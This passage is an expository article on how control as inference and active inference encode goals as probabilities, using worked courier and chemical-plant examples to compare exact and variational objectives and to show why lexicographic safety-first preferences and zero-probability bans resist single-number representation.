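# Representing lexicographic and unbounded preferences in probabilistic goal encodings

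## What does it mean to write a goal as a probability?

Control as inference and active inference are two mathematical frameworks for describing how an agent, such as an animal, a robot or a trading program, chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Economists and most artificial intelligence researchers write the goal as a number for each possible outcome, with larger numbers for better outcomes. These two frameworks write it as a probability. Choosing an action then becomes the same sort of calculation as diagnosing a disease from its symptoms. The agent supposes that things have gone well and infers which actions would explain that. Control as inference comes from engineering and machine learning, where it appeals to researchers because they can use statistical inference algorithms for planning. Active inference comes from theoretical neuroscience, where Karl Friston and his colleagues use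 it to model perception and behaviour in living things.

Translating a goal from numbers to probabilities changes how some gambles compare, and some preferences may be lost entirely.

### The ordinary description

At each step, the world is in some *state*, s, and the agent picks an *action*, a. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a), read as "the probability of s′ given s and a". These probabilities make up the *dynamics*, which are deterministic if each action has only one possible result in each state and stochastic otherwise. The agent chooses actions according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory*, τ, is one complete run of states and actions. Each step brings a *reward*, r(s, a), and R is the total reward along the trajectory.

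A policy determines only how probable each trajectory is, so comparing policies means comparing gambles. Reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from reward, normally compares policies by expected reward, E[R], which is the sum of each trajectory's total reward multiplied by its probability. This is a case of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and under the theory an agent should choose the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average utility.

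Suppose a courier has to get a parcel across a river, and the reward is minus the number of hours the parcel is late. If the courier takes the bridge, the parcel is certain to be one hour late. If the courier takes the ferry, the parcel arrives on time with probability ½, but otherwise the ferry breaks down and the parcel is four hours late. The expected reward is −1 for the bridge and ½ × 0 + ½ × (−4) = −2 for the ferry, so the courier should take the bridge.

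### A variable that means "optimal"

A model of states, actions and dynamics contains no trace of what the agent wants. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, puts the goal in by adding one more variable at each step. The *optimality variable* O is a yes/no variable, and O = 1 means that the step was optimal. Nobody ever observes it. It is a device, and all its content lies in the probability that Levine gives it, the *optimality likelihood*:

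p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

Here exp(r) is the number e ≈ 2.718 raised to the power r. A reward of 0 gives probability 1, a reward of −1 gives about 0.37, and a reward of −4 gives about 0.018.

The exponential makes the logarithm of the probability that a whole trajectory was optimal equal to its total reward, R. Given a trajectory, the probability that every step was optimal is the product of the separate probabilities, and a product of exponentials is the exponential of a sum: exp(r₁) × exp(r₂) × … = exp(R). Other choices are possible. In *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference*, Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) point out that the cross-entropy method, a well-known planning algorithm, amounts to giving probability 1 to any trajectory whose reward clears a threshold and 0 to the rest.

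To plan, the agent pretends to have learned that O = 1 at every step, and asks what it must then have done. Bayes' rule gives the answer: the probability of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional (∝) to its probability beforehand times the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The hypotheses are trajectories, so

p(τ | O = 1 throughout) ∝ p(τ) × exp(R(τ))

The first factor, p(τ), is the probability of the trajectory if the agent picks its actions uniformly at random and the states follow the dynamics. Levine notes that assuming uniform actions loses no generality, because any other starting distribution over actions can go into the reward instead. When the dynamics are deterministic, the first factor is the same for every possible trajectory, so the best plan is the most probable one, and a plan with one unit less reward is e times less probable. This posterior distribution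 over trajectories also gives a policy, which is the probability of each action in each state given that everything from there on is optimal.

The reward r must be at most 0 for every state and action, because exp(r) exceeds 1 when r is positive and a probability cannot exceed 1. A reward of +1, for example, would give O = 1 a probability of 2.72 and O = 0 a probability of −1.72. The courier's rewards meet this condition, since a parcel can do no better than arrive on time. Levine regards the condition as mild because one can subtract the largest possible reward from every reward, though this assumes that a largest one exists. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026), a paper on exploration, avoids the condition by replacing the exponential with a logistic curve, which stays between 0 and 1 for any reward.

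### Preferences as a forecast

Active inference writes the goal into the agent's model of the world and has no optimality variable. *On the Relationship Between Active Inference and Control as Inference* (2020) contrasts this with control as inference, which keeps the model unbiased and attaches the goal from outside. In active inference, the agent has *prior preferences*, C, a probability distribution over outcomes that gives high probability to the outcomes it wants. C is formally a forecast, so the agent behaves as though it expected those outcomes and acts to bring them about.

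Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, build such a distribution from a reward function:

C(s) ∝ exp(β R(s))

The factor β is the *inverse temperature*. The name comes from statistical physics, where a system moves among many configurations when hot and settles into those of lowest energy as it cools. When β is near zero, C is almost flat and the agent has hardly any preferences. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best outcomes. With β = 1, the courier's three outcomes (on time, one hour late, four hours late) have probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%.

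Taking logarithms gives log C(s) = β R(s) − constant, where the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. So log C is effectively a utility function. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *Active inference*, say that one can read a reward function as a log prior preference or the other way round, and that only differences between outcomes are meaningful. The two encodings differ in that adding a new outcome to C takes probability away from the old ones, whereas any number of trajectories can each have probability 1 of being optimal.

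The agent chooses by comparing C with Q, the distribution of outcomes that it predicts for a given plan. When the agent can observe the state of the world fully, the *expected free energy* G of the plan is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

G = KL[Q || C] = E_Q[−log C] − H[Q]

The divergence is the average under Q of log(Q/C). It is zero when the forecast and the prediction coincide and positive otherwise, and the agent picks the plan that makes it smallest. The right-hand side splits it in two. The quantity −log C(s) is the *surprise* of an outcome, large for outcomes that C makes improbable, so the first term is expected surprise. The second, H[Q], is the *entropy* of the predicted outcomes, a measure of how spread out they are: zero for a certain outcome and log 2 ≈ 0.69 for a fair coin. (If the agent sees the state only through unreliable observations, G has a further term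 for ambiguity.)

For the courier, with β = 1, the bridge has a surprise of 1.33 and no entropy, so G = 1.33. The ferry has an expected surprise of 2.33 and an entropy of 0.69, so G = 1.63. The bridge is again the better choice, but only by 0.31, compared with 1 for expected reward, because G subtracts the entropy of the ferry's outcomes. If a breakdown loses the courier three hours instead of four, the ferry's expected reward is −1.5, still worse than the bridge's −1, but its expected free energy is lower than the bridge's by 0.19.

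This is what Sajid and colleagues mean when they write that staying consistent with a distribution is different from maximising reward. A pure maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, whereas an agent that matches a distribution tries to visit states in proportion to their probability under C. Matching a distribution may not be desirable, and *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) raises the question of whether a desired distribution is a good way to formulate preferences at all. The discrepancy shrinks as β grows, because β multiplies the reward but not the entropy. In the three-hour case, β = 2 is enough to rank the bridge first again.

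### Two objectives, and a gamble that separates them

In control as inference, "the agent conditions on optimality" can describe two different procedures, which can lead to opposite choices when outcomes depend on chance.

The *exact-inference objective* scores a policy by log E[exp(R)]. Since exp(R) is the probability that a trajectory is optimal throughout, E[exp(R)] is the policy's overall probability of optimality.

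The *variational objective* scores a policy by E[R] plus the entropy of the agent's choices, where E[R] is the expected log-likelihood of optimality. It therefore takes the logarithm before averaging. Millidge and colleagues state the objective in this form. The name comes from variational inference, which replaces a complicated distribution with the closest member of a simpler family. Levine's family consists of the trajectory distributions that some policy could produce under the true dynamics. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so the variational objective is, up to a constant, a lower bound on the log-probability of optimality.

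We can now apply each to the courier. If the courier takes one route for certain, their choices have zero entropy, so the entropy term drops out.

| | Bridge | Ferry |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-inference objective, log E[exp(R)] | −1 | log(½ × 1 + ½ × 0.018) ≈ −0.68 |
| Variational objective, E[R] + entropy | −1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × (−4) = −2 |

The exact-inference objective ranks the ferry first, and the variational objective ranks the bridge first. Longer breakdown delays do not bring the two objectives closer. If a breakdown delays the parcel by four days, the ferry's variational score falls to −48, while its exact-inference score falls only from −0.68 to −0.69. The exact-inference score can never go below log ½, however long the delay, because the trip is certain to count as optimal half of the time, and its probability of counting as optimal the rest of the time cannot be negative.

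Levine finds the same thing in the step-by-step calculation that planning algorithms use. These algorithms work backwards from the end, computing a value V for each state and a value Q for each action in it (this Q has nothing to do with the predictive distribution above). The two versions are

exact inference: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

variational: Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The variational line is the standard reinforcement learning recursion, except that it computes V with a softened maximum over actions. In the exact line, a single very good next state can dominate the average, even when other next states are likely and terrible. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking. An agent that follows these values may take extreme risks if there is some chance of a high reward. He concludes that the unmodified model is often poorly suited to stochastic dynamics.

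The cause is that the agent conditions on success, which is evidence about luck as well as about actions. If the courier took the ferry and the trip was optimal, the posterior probability that the ferry ran is 98%, though the true probability is 50%. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) says that exact inference assumes the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. Levine describes an agent that believes it can influence the dynamics, with a penalty for departing from the true ones. In this example, the penalty is the difference of about 1.33 between the ferry's two scores, which equals the divergence between the true 50–50 chance and the 98–2 posterior. The variational objective removes this freedom because its family contains only trajectories with the true dynamics. When the dynamics are deterministic, luck has no effect, and the two objectives agree about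 every fixed plan.

The exact-inference objective ranks policies as ordinary expected utility would with exp(R) as the utility, because taking the logarithm of E[exp(R)] does not change their order. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, treat this as a general symmetry in which an attitude to risk can be represented either by changing how outcomes are averaged or by keeping the ordinary average and transforming the utility. An agent that follows the exact-inference objective may therefore have false beliefs about ferries, or it may have accurate beliefs and care about exp(R). Its choices are the same on both readings. However, exp(R) lies between 0 and 1 while R can be arbitrarily negative, so a claim about what "probabilistic goals" can express needs to specify the objective.

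### The posterior policy is not the best policy

Even when inference is exact, it is easy to confuse the action the agent probably took, given that all went well, with the action that makes it most probable that all goes well. The *posterior policy* gives the probability of each action given that all went well. For a courier who starts out choosing at random, it gives the ferry 58% and the bridge 42%, in proportion to their probabilities of optimality, 0.51 and 0.37. But the courier is most likely to succeed by always taking the ferry. Following the 58–42 mixture would lower the probability of optimality from 0.51 to 0.45.

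Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, found that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, including computing the posterior and finding the single most probable trajectory. They define planning as finding the policy with the highest exponential utility, and prove that under stochastic dynamics this is a distinct type of inference. In their formulation, the types differ only in which entropy terms they include, and planning, unlike computing the posterior, does not reward randomness in the agent's own actions. They conclude that the older types are adequate for planning only where the environment has little randomness.

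Until recently, it was unclear what the posterior policy optimises under stochastic dynamics. Ito and Kashima (2024) answer this in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence* with a family of control problems indexed by a number η. For small η, each problem is roughly to minimise the average cost plus η/2 times its variance, so a negative η rewards variance instead of penalising it. The cost is negative reward plus a term that discourages predictable actions. The problem at η = 0 is the variational one, and the posterior policy appears in the limit as η falls to −1, which is the sense in which they call it risk-seeking.

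Control as inference also uses an inverse temperature, β, which multiplies the reward: p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(β r(s, a)). Levine writes this factor as 1/α. Millidge and colleagues use β for the temperature itself, so the limit where their β goes to zero is the limit where β goes to infinity here. The next table gives the courier's chance of taking the ferry under four rules.

| Rule | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
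|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the probability of optimality | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Follow the posterior policy | 48% | 58% | 99% |
| Maximise the variational objective | 48% | 27% | 1% |
| Maximise expected reward alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising β makes both of the middle rules more decisive, but the variational courier approaches plain expected reward, while the courier who follows the posterior approaches the action with the best possible outcome, more or less regardless of how likely that outcome is. The courier in the top row switches from bridge to ferry at β ≈ 0.61, and below that value the exact-inference objective agrees with expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show more generally that as β goes to zero, the highest exponential utility (divided by β) becomes the highest expected reward.

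The framework of Rosas and colleagues has two inverse temperatures, one for the agent's choice among actions and one for chance in the environment. The variational objective sets the second to zero, so it takes an ordinary average over chance outcomes. Exact inference uses the same inverse temperature, β, for both, so an agent that becomes more decisive about its actions also becomes more optimistic about the environment.

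The choice of units therefore matters. In expected utility theory, multiplying all utilities by a positive number doesn't change how options are ranked. But if the courier's employer counts lateness in days instead of hours, every reward shrinks by a factor of 24, which is the same as setting β to about 0.04. The best option under the exact-inference objective then changes from the ferry to the bridge. Under the variational objective, the bridge is better in any units, although switching to days moves the optimal mixture closer to fifty-fifty.

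### Two hard cases

The courier's preferences fit easily into both frameworks because every hour has the same value and no outcome is better than arriving on time. Lexicographic and unbounded preferences are harder to fit into either one.

One is strict priority. The manager of a chemical plant may hold that no profit, however large, justifies any increase in the chance of a fatal accident, and use profit only to choose between equally safe plans. This is a *lexicographic order*. As with the order of words in a dictionary, the second criterion matters only when the first is tied. In general, no single utility number can represent such an order, yet both frameworks build their probabilities from such a number. Can a probability still represent the order, perhaps by using zeros or a limit in which β goes to infinity?

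The other is a good that can always increase. A charity may value each further life saved as much as the one before, so every outcome has a better one. Its reward has no upper limit, but the optimality likelihood cannot exceed 1 and the probabilities in C must add up to 1. Can either framework represent the charity's goal without capping it?

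## Why can no single number represent a lexicographic ranking?

The manager of the chemical plant compares plans by x, the probability that nobody dies, and y, the profit. The manager prefers (x, y) to (x′, y′) if x is greater than x′, or if x equals x′ and y is greater than y′. A single number can represent this ranking if some function u gives every pair a real number and always gives the preferred pair the higher number. The function can be arbitrarily complicated and need not be an average.

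Every pair can have its own real number, but no assignment of numbers preserves the manager's ranking, as Debreu (1954) proved in *Representation of a preference ordering by a numerical function*. For example, if profits also lie between 0 and 1, one can interleave the decimal digits, which turns (0.12, 0.90) into 0.1920 and (0.13, 0.00) into 0.1030. The manager prefers the second pair because it is safer, yet it has the lower number.

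### Debreu's argument

Suppose such a function u exists, and consider only two profits, £1 and £2. At every safety level x, the manager prefers £2 to £1, so u(x, 2) is greater than u(x, 1). The numbers between u(x, 1) and u(x, 2) form an interval, I(x).

Now take another safety level, x′, that is higher than x, if only by a hair. Safety comes first, so the manager prefers (x′, 1) to (x, 2). Therefore

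u(x, 1) < u(x, 2) < u(x′, 1) < u(x′, 2)

and I(x) ends before I(x′) begins. Each safety level has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.

Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers), so we can choose one from each I(x). Because the intervals do not overlap, different safety levels get different rational numbers, so there must be at least as many rational numbers as safety levels.

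There are not enough fractions to give each safety level its own. The fractions are *countable*, which means that one can arrange them in a list that eventually reaches each of them. No list reaches every real number between 0 and 1. Given any list, one can write a decimal whose first digit differs from the first digit of the first number, whose second digit differs from the second digit of the second, and so on. This decimal is nowhere on the list. So the safety levels outnumber the fractions, and u cannot exist.

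The argument works even if the profits differ by a penny instead of £1, because u has to jump by some amount at every safety level, and the number line has room for only countably many separate jumps. It also applies to rankings of single numbers, not just pairs. Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, ranks the numbers from −1 to 1 by their distance from zero, and puts the positive number above the negative one when the distances are equal. This ranking has no utility function, for the same reason.

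### Rankings that do fit on a line

If the manager counts accidents instead of comparing probabilities, a single number can represent the ranking, even when profits have no upper limit. One such number is u = −a + y/(1 + y), where a is the number of fatal accidents and y is the profit in millions of pounds. The second term rises with profit but never reaches 1, so no profit makes up for an accident.

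| | £0 | £1m | £9m | £99m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| One accident | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Two accidents | −2 | −1.5 | −1.1 | −1.01 |

Every number in the top row is higher than every number in the second row, and so on down the table.

A consistent ranking of a finite set of options always has a utility function, and Fishburn proves the same for countable sets. His method takes the options one at a time and gives the first one the number 0. An option better than all the earlier ones gets a number above theirs, and one worse than all of them gets a number below. Otherwise, the option gets a fraction between the numbers of its nearest neighbours, which is always possible because there is a fraction between any two different numbers. The method doesn't extend to the set of all pairs of real numbers, because it works through a list and no list contains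 all of them.

A single number can represent even a complicated lexicographic ranking if the set is countable. One of Fishburn's exercises ranks pairs first by a fraction from 0 to 1 and then by a positive whole number. There are infinitely many fractions between any two others, but each can have its own interval on the line if the intervals shrink fast enough. One solution lists the fractions and gives the first an interval of length ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛, and so on, so that the lengths add up to 1. It then arranges the intervals without overlap, in order of the fractions' size, and spreads the whole numbers out in order inside each interval.

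Fishburn also states exactly which rankings have a utility function. The ranking must be consistent, and some countable set of options must be dense in it, meaning that whenever one of two options outside the set is better than the other, a member of the set lies between them. The fractions are dense in this sense among the real numbers. For the manager's pairs, only plans with safety level x lie between (x, 1) and (x, 2), so a dense set would need at least one member for each x and would be uncountable.

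### Gambles over three outcomes

The utilities in the table correctly rank outcomes that are certain, but a manager who maximised expected utility would break the safety rule. A plan that is certain to earn £1m safely has a utility of 0.5. Another plan earns £99m but has a 1% chance of one fatal accident. Its expected utility is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × (−0.01) = 0.98, so the manager would choose it over the safe plan.

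A better choice of utilities cannot solve the problem. Suppose the only possible outcomes are disaster, £1 and £2. A gamble gives disaster with probability d, £2 with probability q, and £1 with probability 1 − d − q. Of two gambles, the agent prefers the one with the lower d, and if d is the same for both, the one with the higher q.

Three outcomes are easy to rank with numbers, but each gamble over them is a pair of real numbers, (d, q), so Debreu's argument applies. For each d below 1, the gamble that otherwise gives £2 must score higher than the gamble that otherwise gives £1, and there is an interval between the two scores. A gamble with a lower d must score higher whatever its q, so the intervals for different values of d cannot overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but there are more values of d than fractions. No rule that gives each gamble one real number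 can represent this ranking, even if the rule does not average utilities.

The failure also appears in a single comparison of expected utilities. Suppose £2 has a utility of 2, £1 a utility of 1, and disaster a utility of −1,000,000. A gamble that gives disaster with probability ε, and £2 otherwise, has an expected utility of 2 − 1,000,002ε. This exceeds the utility of a certain £1 whenever ε is below about one in a million. If disaster has a utility of minus one billion, the threshold falls to about one in a billion. The threshold stays above zero for any finite utility, so the agent will always accept some risk of disaster for an extra pound.

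### The continuity axiom

Von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility from axioms about preferences among gambles. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state four of them:

- *Completeness*: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r.
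- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two is better.
- *Continuity*: if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then there is a probability α such that the agent is indifferent between q and a gamble that gives p with probability α and r otherwise.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every gamble as the agent does.

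The ranking of gambles by (d, q) satisfies the first three. It is complete and transitive because it compares numbers one after the other. It also satisfies independence. Mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble, so that each keeps a weight of α, multiplies their differences in d and q by α. Neither difference changes sign, so the same gamble remains better.

A lexicographic ranking that puts avoiding disaster first violates continuity. Let p be a certain £2, q a certain £1 and r disaster, and let a mixture give p with probability α and r otherwise. If α = 1, the mixture is £2, which is better than £1. For any α below 1, the mixture has some chance of disaster, which makes it worse than £1. So no value of α makes the agent indifferent between the mixture and q.

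Whether a rational agent must satisfy continuity is disputed. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017), in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions*, note that authors often present it as a merely technical condition. They repeat a common counterexample with three outcomes: an extra dollar, a comfortable status quo and being tortured to death. It seems at least permissible to prefer the status quo to every gamble between the other two. A familiar reply is that people already take tiny risks of a terrible death for small gains, for example when they drive across town to a cheaper shop. On this view, the example mostly shows how badly people imagine small probabilities. This reply works against somebody who claims never to make such trades, but it does not show that refusing them would be irrational.

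McCarthy and colleagues also give a less direct argument for doubting continuity. Its two standard versions are equivalent for agents that satisfy independence and can compare any two gambles. Without the assumption that agents can compare any two gambles, the versions are not equivalent, and one version combined with a modest strengthening of the other implies that assumption. Many philosophers and economists find it plausible that some options are incomparable. If they are right, the intuitions behind continuity lead to a false conclusion here, and one might doubt them in other cases too.

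### Hausner's theorem

Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity assumption in a paper that follows Debreu's in the 1954 volume *Decision Processes*. He proved that if preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, one can still rank gambles by expected utility, but each outcome may need a list of utilities instead of one. Under *lexicographic expected utility*, as this is called, the agent takes the expected value of each utility on the list separately. It then compares two gambles by their first expected utilities, looks at the second only if the first are equal, and so on.

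For the three outcomes, two utilities are enough: (−1, 0) for disaster, (0, 1) for £1 and (0, 2) for £2. A gamble that gives disaster with probability d, £2 with probability q and £1 otherwise has expected utilities (−d, 1 − d + q). The first is higher when disaster is less likely. If two gambles have the same d, the second is higher for the gamble with the higher q.

These utilities are not unique. We can rescale each one, or add any multiple of the first to the second, without changing the ranking, because the second matters only when options have equal expected first utility. Disaster could have the utilities (−1, 50) or (−1, −50), so the second number is not the price of a disaster in pounds. But adding a multiple of the second utility to the first would let money compensate for danger.

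The list of utilities may have to be infinite. Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem with a finite number of utilities and put no condition on the set of outcomes, which makes the theorem too strong. McCarthy and colleagues prove a general version that allows infinitely many utilities. They sort differences in value into levels. The difference between disaster and £1 is on a higher level than the difference between £1 and £2, because even a tiny chance of getting £1 instead of disaster outweighs near certainty of getting £2 instead of £1. Each level needs its own utility, and they prove that the levels can form any order, including infinite ones.

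An agent might, for example, face an endless series of possible disasters, each infinitely less important than the one before. It prefers the gamble with the lower probability of the first disaster, breaks ties by the probability of the second, and so on. Its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but a list of ten utilities can't represent its preferences between gambles that differ only in the probabilities of the eleventh and later disasters.

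If there are finitely many outcomes, say n, then n − 1 utilities are always enough, a result that McCarthy and colleagues draw from earlier work. The n probabilities of a gamble must add up to one, so only n − 1 of them can vary freely, and every level uses up at least one of these. A finite list of utilities can also be enough when there are infinitely many outcomes. The plant manager, for example, needs only two utilities although there are infinitely many possible profits. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility*, which derives Hausner's theorem more simply, also treats the finite-dimensional case separately.

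The omission affects the general theorem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* about agents that act over time. The outcomes in that theorem are sequences of events, and there are infinitely many of these, so a finite list is an extra assumption. The omission does not affect the paper's main result, which derives exactly two utilities from another axiom.

Debreu's impossibility result concerns real numbers. In *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, Herzberg (2009) proves that one number per outcome can be enough if utilities can be hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small quantities. Herzberg gives infinitely good outcomes, such as salvation in Pascal's wager, utilities of I, I², I³ and so on, where I is an infinite number. For the three outcomes here, disaster could have a utility of −I. Any real-valued difference in the probability of disaster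 would then outweigh any difference in money. However, control as inference and active inference use ordinary probabilities, which are real numbers, so they would need a different theory of probability to use this solution.

### Safety First

Hausner's theorem does not explain when an agent needs two utilities and what they stand for. Shakerinava and colleagues answer this for the case in which one outcome is infinitely bad. They write o† for this outcome and count every outcome that is not exactly as bad as o† as safe. Their *Safety First* axiom is:

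for all safe gambles p and q, and every ε > 0, a gamble that gives o† with probability ε and p otherwise is worse than q

Even if p is the best safe gamble and q the worst, the agent prefers q when p comes with any chance of o†. The axiom contradicts continuity if the agent prefers one safe gamble to another, so Shakerinava and colleagues assume continuity only among safe gambles. They keep completeness, transitivity and independence for all gambles.

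The central lemma is that an agent of this kind compares gambles first by their probability of safety, and considers what happens in the safe case only if those probabilities are equal. The Safety First axiom itself covers only comparisons with gambles that are certain to be safe, and independence extends it to the rest. Suppose one gamble gives a 1% chance of disaster and £1 otherwise, while another gives a 2% chance of disaster and £2 otherwise. Both contain a 1% chance of disaster, so by independence we can remove this common part and compare what is left. The first gamble becomes a certain £1, and the second becomes a 1 in 99 chance of disaster with £2 otherwise. By Safety First, the certain £1 is better, so the first gamble is better than the second.

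It follows that two utilities are enough. Shakerinava and colleagues give o† the utilities (−1, 0) and every safe outcome o the utilities (0, u′(o)), where u′ is an ordinary utility function for safe outcomes. If a gamble is safe with probability α and gives the safe gamble p in that case, its expected utilities are

(α − 1, α × u′(p))

The first utility is minus the probability of disaster. The second is the expected utility in the safe case, multiplied by α. The factor α doesn't affect choices, because the second utility is only used to compare gambles with the same α. The next table ranks four gambles from best to worst.

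| Gamble | Disaster | £1 | £2 | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe coin toss | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 1.5) |
| Certain £1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 1) |
| £2 with a small risk | 0.001 | 0 | 0.999 | (−0.001, 1.998) |
| £1 with a small risk | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 | (−0.001, 0.999) |

The third gamble has the highest second utility, but it ranks below both safe gambles.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that act over time, assuming that past events do not affect preferences about the future. One can then compute both utilities backwards from the end, as planning algorithms do with ordinary rewards. A safe event leaves the first utility unchanged and adds its reward to the second, weighted by the probability that everything afterwards is safe. Suppose the plant runs one shift that safely earns £1m, then another that has a 10% chance of a fatal accident and otherwise earns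 £1m. The second shift alone has expected utilities (−0.1, 0.9). If later profits count as much as earlier ones, the two shifts together have (−0.1, 0.9 × 1 + 0.9) = (−0.1, 1.8).

The calculation gives an accident the utilities (−1, 0) however much the plant has earned beforehand. Under Safety First, all disasters are equally bad, so the manager cannot prefer one death to two, or prefer that the plant earned something before the accident. Hausner's theorem allows such preferences. For example, the first utility could be minus the number of deaths, and the second could be profit. Safety First is a simple case of strict priority, and other cases also need more than one number.

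### One log-probability for every gamble

The optimality likelihood and C each give an outcome a single log-probability, which is a real number as long as the probability is positive. For fixed plans, the variational and exact-inference objectives are both cases of expected utility with one utility per outcome. Both therefore satisfy continuity, so neither can rank the gambles over disaster, £1 and £2 by (d, q).

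Expected free energy includes an entropy term, so it is not an expected utility, and the theorem about the four axioms does not apply to it. Debreu's argument still applies, because expected free energy gives each distribution over the three outcomes one real number, and no such rule can rank all the distributions in lexicographic order. Any other formula for combining C with the predicted outcomes would fail for the same reason if it also produced a single real number.

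An agent could have two optimality variables, one for safety and one for profit. If it compared plans by the expected log-likelihood of the first and used the second only to break ties, it would rank them as in Hausner's theorem. But the probabilities don't encode this order, so it would have to be specified separately. If the agent conditions on both variables at once, their log-likelihoods add up, just as those of separate steps do. The sum is again a single number, so enough profit can make up for a loss of safety.

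The impossibility depends on requiring one likelihood or one C to rank every possible gamble. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough for a particular task when the environment is known and fixed. If there are only finitely many plans, for example, there is a smallest difference in risk between plans that are not equally safe, so a large enough finite penalty for disaster will outweigh any difference in profit. A digital computer can also store only finitely many probabilities, so a single score can rank every gamble it can represent. Writing the digits of one criterion after those of the other produces such a score, with about twice as many digits as either criterion alone.

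## Can a probability of zero stand for an absolute priority?

A log-probability is finite unless the probability is zero. If the plant manager gives a fatal accident an optimality likelihood of 0, its reward is log 0, or minus infinity, which no finite profit can offset. In active inference, the manager would set C(accident) = 0, which makes an accident infinitely surprising.

Debreu's argument still applies when zeros are allowed, because they add only a single point to the bottom of the number line, while the lexicographic ranking of gambles needs uncountably many separate intervals. But an agent can act well without ranking every gamble correctly, as long as the best available plan ranks first, and an encoding with zeros sometimes ranks that plan first.

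### How a zero removes a trajectory

The probability that a whole trajectory is optimal is a product over its steps, so one zero anywhere makes the product zero. For deterministic dynamics, *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (2021) gives the resulting distribution as

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z if τ never enters a forbidden state, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over the permitted trajectories. Removing the forbidden trajectories scales up all the others by the same factor. Their relative probabilities stay the same, so the ban does not disturb the agent's other preferences.

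The formula comes from research on constraint inference, which works out what an expert refuses to do from their behaviour. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a method for finding the ban that removes the most probability without removing any trajectory the expert took. If somebody always walks round the edge of a room although the direct route is shorter, a ban on the middle of the room makes their behaviour much more probable. But a single walk across the middle has probability zero under that ban, so it refutes the ban no matter how many detours came before.

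### When a safe plan exists

Let u be the plant's profit minus its profit in the best possible year, in millions of pounds, so u is never positive. An accident has a reward of minus infinity. The manager has three plans.

| Plan | Chance of accident | u if safe | Variational objective | Exact-inference objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Standard | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
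| Rushed | 1% | 0 | −∞ | log 0.99 ≈ −0.01 |

The variational objective ranks the plans as the manager wants. Any chance of an accident brings the average down to minus infinity, so the rushed plan comes last, and profit decides between the other two. Expected free energy also rules out the rushed plan, since its expected surprise is infinite and its entropy is finite. An agent that follows the variational objective normally gives every action some probability, because the entropy term rewards variety. The zero stops it from choosing the rushed plan at random, because even a tiny probability of doing so would lower the objective to minus infinity.

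The exact-inference objective ranks the rushed plan first, even though two plans carry no risk. An accident adds zero to E[exp(R)] rather than subtracting from it, so a 1% chance of an accident reduces the score by only 1%. At these profits, the manager would prefer the rushed plan to the standard one until the rushed plan's chance of an accident reached 39%. Under this objective, a zero works as an absolute ban only if the dynamics are deterministic, so that each plan is certain either to cause an accident or to avoid one.

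Planning researchers met the same issue in problems where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest expected cost. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies *dead ends*, states from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, such as a crashed aeroplane. If the agent can avoid dead ends with certainty, giving them an infinite cost is enough to define the right plan, though not every algorithm can find it. Value iteration, which repeatedly updates the cost of every state, does not converge because the costs of the dead ends keep growing. Heuristic search updates only the states its current best plan can reach. As the costs of dead ends grow, the plan stops including them, and the search can finish.

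### When every plan carries some risk

No chemical plant is perfectly safe. Suppose the manager can choose only between a careful plan that is 99% safe, with u = −2, and a fast plan that is 50% safe, with u = −0.1.

Under the variational objective, both score minus infinity:

careful: 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−∞) = −∞

fast: 0.5 × (−0.1) + 0.5 × (−∞) = −∞

The objective gives the same score to a 1% risk of death, a 50% risk, and certain death. The manager wanted safety to matter more than anything else, but when no plan is perfectly safe, neither safety nor profit affects the choice. Expected free energy has the same problem, since both plans diverge infinitely from C.

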